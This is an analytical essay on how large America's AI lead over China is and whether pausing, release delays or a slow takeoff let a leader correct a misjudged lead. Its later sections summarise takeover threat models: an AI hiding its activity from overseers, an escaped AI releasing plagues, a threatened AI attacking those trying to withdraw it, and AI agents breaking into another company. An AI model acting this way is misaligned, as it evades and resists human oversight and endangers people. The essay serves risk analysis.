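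America can also slow China directly. On 19 November 2026 a new US rule began to restrict overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. By the same conversion, losing all remote access would put China about 1.3 months further behind, and losing the smuggled chips too would increase that to 2.8 months. If Chinese developers lost a quarter of their computing power, American developers could give up a quarter of theirs and keep the same 16-fold advantage.

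Individual companies differ widely from these averages. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Alibaba and Tencent have stockpiles of Nvidia chips they could use instead. Chinese companies might also find new places to rent computing power, or replace some of what they lost with Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

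It is harder to estimate how much of its lead America would lose by limiting automated research. The conversion from computing power to months of lead comes from a period when people did most of the research, but Ho expects AI to speed up research substantially within a few years. The companies with the most chips can run the most automated researchers, so America's lead could grow even if its advantage in computing power stayed the same. If American companies accepted a strict limit, they would lose that growth as well as part of their current lead. Chinese companies might continue automating research, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models assisted in its own training.

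ChinaTalk's conclusion is strongest while AI research still depends mainly on people. In a fast takeoff, a Chinese developer that had caught up by copying could automate its own research and no longer need a leader to copy. The follower's reliance on copying would then stop protecting the leader, at the time when a month of progress was worth most.

### Holding models back for longer

A government could instead let companies keep building at full speed but make them test each model longer before release. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing, because capability inside the companies grows as fast as before. It expects release delays to preserve America's true lead, and perhaps lengthen it, because Chinese developers would wait longer for anything new to copy.

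Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The true lead is nine months, but anyone who goes by release dates will count seven. Now suppose a new rule delays the release of the next model, finished the following January, until September.

If the Chinese company doesn't depend on American releases, it will still match the new model in October. The true lead remains nine months, but the gap in release dates falls to one month. If it depends on them completely, it won't match the model until the following April. The true lead then grows to 15 months, while the gap in release dates remains seven months.

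Public comparisons would therefore show a steady or shrinking American lead even if the true lead was growing. Scaling01 suspects that something like this already happened in July, when Kimi K3 appeared to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. A government that judged its lead by public leaderboards might abandon a policy that was working.

Longer delays before a model goes on sale would also keep rivals from buying access to it and training on its outputs, a practice called distillation that companies have struggled to stop by other means. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also explains that hiding a model's reasoning isn't enough to protect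 its coding ability, because customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on those actions.

But a delay doesn't stop theft, and employees can still change jobs or talk about their work. The delay might also have little effect at first, because Chinese developers could spend months learning from models already on sale. If they have been copying only because it is quick, they may be able to build what they need themselves.

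The companies would bear most of the cost. Anthropic's measures against distillation alone might reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent, and a six-month wait would presumably reduce it much more. ChinaTalk argues that the lost customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese companies. Even so, losing revenue could reduce the lead later, since the companies use revenue to pay for chips.

The better policy depends on the danger. If people mainly fear that criminals will misuse a public model, a longer delay before release gives testers more time and may not reduce the lead. If they fear losing control of a model inside the company, keeping it there for another six months doesn't help much, especially if researchers are using it to build the next one. Only a limit on development addresses that risk, but it is harder to limit development without losing some of the lead. ChinaTalk notes that a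 government could combine a release delay with a development limit.

### How large a lead would be enough

None of this will persuade a government to slow down if it always wants a larger lead first. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how far ahead was far enough, and she thinks the measured lead has little influence on the decision. China has consistently been months behind on benchmarks, yet people keep saying it is catching up or about to win.

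She thinks this is because people add other worries to the measured gap. One is that China, which generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, might power more data centres. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and that China is short of advanced chips, not power. People also point to prominent Chinese researchers who have gone home. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Neither worry is about benchmarks, so a larger benchmark lead can't settle it. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

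Qian's evidence about what officials think comes from conversations on one trip and from the policies they support. Officials could also reply that electricity and talent affect how long a lead will last, even if they don't affect its present size. Qian answers that neither would change the position at the frontier much during a slowdown of the length people are proposing.

A government could work out a number in advance:

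Lead needed = months of slowing × lead lost per month + allowance for error

Suppose a leader wants to slow down for six months and thinks its estimate of its lead could be three months too high. If each month of slowing uses up a full month of lead, the estimated lead needs to be at least nine months. If drafting halves that loss, six months is enough. ChinaTalk's estimate of about nine months for America's lead would be enough in either case, but Epoch's average of seven would be enough only if drafting halves the loss.

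Qian's suspicion may soon be tested. In November Tom's Hardware reported that the new chip controls and the measures against distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. She will have been right if that happens and the officials who said a lead of six to nine months was too short to slow down then ask for 12.

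## Whether a slow takeoff lets a leader correct its estimate

People who expect a slow takeoff tend to think that a leader that misjudges its lead will find out in time to respond, since it would have years to compare itself with its rivals. It could speed up again if it had paused too long, or go back and do the safety work it had skipped if it had rushed.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the best-known case for expecting a slow takeoff. He argued that people can work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AI before the most powerful kind. That earlier AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the most powerful kind would bring.

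Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce much of the essay alongside objections from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano imagines a company raising enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could "merely radically transform the world" and collect six months of huge profits. He similarly argues that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it.

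In the fast takeoff Christiano argued against, economic growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. In the slow takeoff he described, people live through the 30 percent stage, which a leader could hardly miss. A rival six months behind would have AI almost as good as the leader's, so neither could easily dominate the other. A leader that paused and saw the gap closing could then start again and still compete. This last step is an inference from Christiano's argument, which was about how takeoff would go, not about misjudged leads.

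### Four conditions

Having more time doesn't guarantee a safe correction. Four things also have to be true:

1. The leader notices the error in time.
2. The leader can regain speed.
3. The rival has not locked in its gain.
4. People can still withdraw any unsafe system.

A leader can't correct its mistake until it notices that its estimate was wrong. If it paused too long, it then has to regain speed before its rival makes the ground it gained permanent. A leader that rushed already has the speed, so its recovery depends mostly on whether it can withdraw what it built.

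### A leader that paused too long

Suppose a leader pauses, believing it is six months ahead when it is really three months ahead. If it learns the truth after two months, it can resume with a one-month lead, but if it learns after four months, it is already a month behind. If it then advances 25 percent faster than its rival, it gains a quarter of a month each month and needs four months to catch up.

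| | Capability doubles every 12 months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's advantage when the leader learns the truth | 1.06 times | 2 times |
| Growth in the rival's capability while the leader catches up | 1.26 times | 16 times |
| Time until the rival gains an ability three doublings away | 36 months | 3 months |

If the ability in the last row is something like disabling other companies' data centres, the rival gets it a month before the leader catches up in the fast takeoff, whereas in the slow takeoff the leader catches up 32 months before the rival gets it.

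The rival passes the leader after three months whether takeoff is fast or slow, so a slow takeoff doesn't give the leader more time to notice its mistake. But noticing late harms the leader much less when takeoff is slow.

The example depends heavily on the leader being 25 percent faster than its rival. A leader that is only 10 percent faster needs ten months to draw level, and one that just matches its rival's speed never catches up. The extra speed could come from chips the leader installed during the pause, or from staff who move back from safety work. Now that the leader is behind, it can also use its rival's models to catch up, if the rival sells them. Even at 25 percent faster, the leader would need 16 months to rebuild its original three-month lead.

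Restarting takes time too. If the leader needs a month to restart a large training run, learning its true lead after two months leaves it level with its rival instead of a month ahead.

### A leader that rushed

Suppose a leader thinks it is one month ahead when it is really six months ahead, and deploys an untested system. Two months later, it learns its true lead and finds a fault in the system. If its rival has progressed at the same rate, the leader is still six months ahead and still has time for safety work.

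The leader first has to stop using the faulty system. If the last version it trusts is six months old, going back to that version uses up a six-month lead, unless the leader can reuse some of the research done since. The faulty system is 1.41 times as capable as the old version if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A company might accept the smaller loss to be safe, but with the larger one it would be under great pressure to keep the faulty system and patch it.

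A leader may also be unable to take back work it has delegated to AI systems. In an interview, Filan and Christiano (2021) discuss a future in which people have delegated much of their intellectual work to AI systems that greatly outnumber them and don't do what they want. When Filan asks why people couldn't take the work back, Christiano answers that one problem is having nothing comparably efficient to delegate it to instead. If AI systems do 95 percent of a laboratory's research, switching them off cuts its output to a twentieth until it finds a replacement.

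A slow takeoff could make AI harder to withdraw by giving people longer to become dependent on it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that, in a slow takeoff, AI would be a significant feature of the world long before it surpassed humans. A fault found in the third year might affect hospitals, banks and power companies that had laid off the people who used to do the work long before. In a takeoff of a few weeks, most of those people would still have their jobs.

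### Whether the warnings would come in time

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AI systems will come before stronger ones, but he doubts they will come early enough to help anyone. He gives the example of the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. He says an almost-critical pile existed about an hour earlier.

He compares recursive self-improvement to the pile's multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the one before. After 5,000 generations, a pile with a factor of 0.999 has less than 1 percent of the neutrons it started with, while a pile with a factor of 1.001 has about 148 times its starting number. AI research has a similar threshold at the point where each doubling of ability starts to take less time than the last. A leader just below the threshold could wrongly conclude from its steady progress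 that it had years to correct its estimate.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how long AI will stay mediocre at improving itself. Yudkowsky suggested a month, or possibly an hour. The evidence since then favours Christiano, who expected longer. About a year after Anthropic's progress began to speed up, METR found that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions independently. Yudkowsky could reply that a system that helps human researchers isn't yet improving itself in the sense he meant, and that the final stage could still be short.

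His other objections are harder to settle. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its activity has a reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything, so the most important warning might never come. He also expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from doing much in the wider economy. In his main scenario, the world economy grows at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on a forecasting model, distinguishes how quickly AI improves from how quickly its effect on the world grows. A leader that watched only economic statistics could miss rapid progress inside a rival's laboratory.

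People can also ignore a warning. Christiano expected that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, everyone would probably be "freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when governments saw the danger and still didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. People responded better to OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which helped persuade Amodei to support pacing. But Anthropic delayed by only six weeks, and companies may react less to a warning that they are misjudging a rival than to AI agents breaking into another company.

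Gradual progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's forecast, which the post discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could pass only one in the first three years.

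### A small edge in one dangerous skill

The recovery example assumes that a rival 1.06 times as capable poses no great threat. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* gives the main reason to doubt this. He asks which abilities an AI would need in order to dominate, and at what level, rather than how quickly it would improve at everything.

In his scenario, an AI gets better at biological attack than people are at defending against it, while being only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, builds up its own infrastructure with drone factories it has bought legally, and takes over the facilities people abandon. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. (Schneier also says that society has mostly won so far, because attackers couldn't do enough damage.)

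If Sotala is right, a leader could lose its chance to recover while general measures of capability still showed the two sides almost level. The leader would have to track its rival's most dangerous skills separately, even though the rival has most reason to hide them.

The scenario is more plausible for an AI that has escaped control than for a rival company or government. Sotala notes that countries generally avoid using engineered plagues because the disease could spread to their own people. An AI has no body to infect, but it needs electricity, so it has a reason not to destroy the people who run the power plants until it can replace them. A reader, Vadim Kosoy, replied that this protection will weaken as infrastructure becomes more automated. A slow takeoff gives people more time to find a dangerous system, but also to automate the power plants.

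Sotala adds that a threatened AI might attack even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild afterward. That is a serious problem for a leader that has rushed, because trying to withdraw the AI could threaten it.

### Kokotajlo's historical argument

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responded to people who cited Christiano to argue that no single project could dominate. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

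He began by arguing that a 30-year technological lead is powerful. By 1860, a few iron-hulled steamships could have beaten all of the best fleets of 1850. On a scale like chess's Elo ratings, he put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90 percent chance of winning a war between them. These examples led him to think that a lead of 0.3 to three years could be enough in a takeoff.

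These contests between eras are imaginary, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. A country also needs more than better weapons to supply its armies and govern what it conquers. But his examples make it plausible that a technological gap too short to matter in one century could be overwhelming in a century of faster progress.

He argued that a project could get so far ahead by keeping its discoveries to itself while using everyone else's public ones. He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly when research sped up, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. The project would give up sales by keeping its discoveries to itself, but he thought investors or a government could fund it for about five years. DeepMind was then losing something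 like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but by his own conversion they would be worth 5 to 50 years. The lead would therefore be worth less than 30 years across most of the range of speeds he considered.

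### What he withdrew and what he kept

Kokotajlo found a more important error himself. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* breaks the argument into three steps: a short lead would be enough to dominate, AI developers could plausibly have such a lead when takeoff starts, and the leader would have a reasonable chance of keeping it for a few years. He withdrew his argument for the last step because he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. For a project that relied mostly on public research, keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. Commenters had repeatedly attacked this step, but as far as he could tell, none had spotted the mistake.

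He still held that a lead of 0.3 to three years would probably be enough, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. He also thought decisive advantages were probably more likely this time than in the past, since AI research could speed up more than spying did. In his view, a company could gain such an advantage by taking over the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without having to fight a country.

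Christiano disagreed about companies, but the review quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less and less time as progress accelerated. So even the leading advocate of slow takeoff doesn't think it rules out a permanent national lead.

The correction helps a leader that has paused too long, because shared research would also shorten the lead of the rival that overtook it. The parts Kokotajlo kept threaten that leader less than they seem to. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. By his conversion, that gap would be worth 30 years only if progress were about 51 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The one-month lead in the recovery example would require progress 360 times as fast, which is far outside his range. A rival would need a much longer lead,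 or one especially dangerous skill, to make its gain permanent.

### How slowness can hurt the leader

If leaks happen at human speed, a longer takeoff has more of them. A rival that steals one important method a year would steal three during a three-year takeoff and probably none during a three-month one. Kokotajlo gives this as the reason no country dominated during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its early machines from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs had decades to smuggle the designs past its customs officers. A commenter responding to Forethought makes the same point about AI. If China's progress were 100 times as fast as normal, ideas wouldn't reach the United States 100 times as fast. A leader that has been overtaken would benefit from leaks from the new leader, but leaks may leave a leader that is still ahead with a smaller margin than it is relying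 on.

New rivals can also appear. In a 2014 piece for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would allow more safety work, and more work that builds on earlier results, but would also give competitors time to catch up with their own systems. They weren't sure whether several powerful projects would be good or bad overall, although this would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term.

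A leader with more competitors has more chances to misjudge its margin. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of being secretly much closer than it looks, the chance that at least one is closer is 19 percent with two rivals and 47 percent with six. If Christiano is right about profits, there will probably be more competitors, because six months of huge earnings from a weaker system would attract investors to every company that might build the next one.

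Slow growth also makes a wrong estimate harder to detect. The recovery example assumes that the leader learns the truth after four months at either speed, but the leader might not be able to tell it is behind until its rival is 25 percent more capable.

| | Capability doubles every 12 months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind the leader is when it notices | 3.9 months | 10 days |
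| Time to draw level if it is 25 percent faster | 15 months | 39 days |
| Growth in the rival's capability meanwhile | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |

The slow takeoff now has no advantage, because the leader takes proportionally longer to notice its mistake. A slow takeoff helps only with delays that don't depend on its speed, such as the time a board needs to meet or engineers need to restart a training run. If leaders discover their mistakes mainly from published test scores, slowness may help much less than Christiano's argument suggests. It could help a great deal if they learn from inspectors or intelligence agencies, which could see a rival's unreleased models long before the gap showed up in public.

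Some advantages grow without any obvious warning. If a rival's economy grows five percentage points faster than the leader's because it uses AI better, the leader could easily attribute the difference after one year to something else. After ten years, the rival's economy has grown more than 60 percent relative to the leader's. In RAND's model, investment could make such a gap last. Forethought describes a more extreme case, in which a country outgrows the rest of the world through accelerating growth. That country wouldn't have to attack anyone or break any international norms, so its rivals might never see an event that called for a response.

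### What a slow takeoff secures

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents a case that a slow takeoff beginning soon might be the safest way to reach human-level AI, and reports that the case was stronger than its writers had expected. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall but isn't unambiguously safer.

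A slow takeoff most clearly helps a leader that misjudged its lead and paused slightly too long. It can discover the mistake a month or two late, fall slightly behind and still recover, as long as its rival has no decisive skill in reserve. A slow takeoff gives less protection to a leader that rushed. That leader can probably fall back on an older version that is nearly as good, but the faulty system might prevent people from switching it off, or its users might be unable to manage without it.

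A leader can make better use of a slow takeoff by pausing in stages. It can stop for one month, measure its lead again and then decide whether to stop for another, rather than committing to six months at the start. In the recovery example, a good measurement at the end of the first or second month would keep it in front. But if capability doubled every month, the rival's would have doubled once or twice by then, and a three-month takeoff would leave hardly any time for another stage. Each stage also requires new evidence. A leader that repeats the same flawed comparison every month will keep extending the pause until its rival has passed it.

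Anthropic could use its January review to measure its lead again, as well as its progress on safety. If the lead was shorter than the company had thought, it could find that out before using up any more of it.
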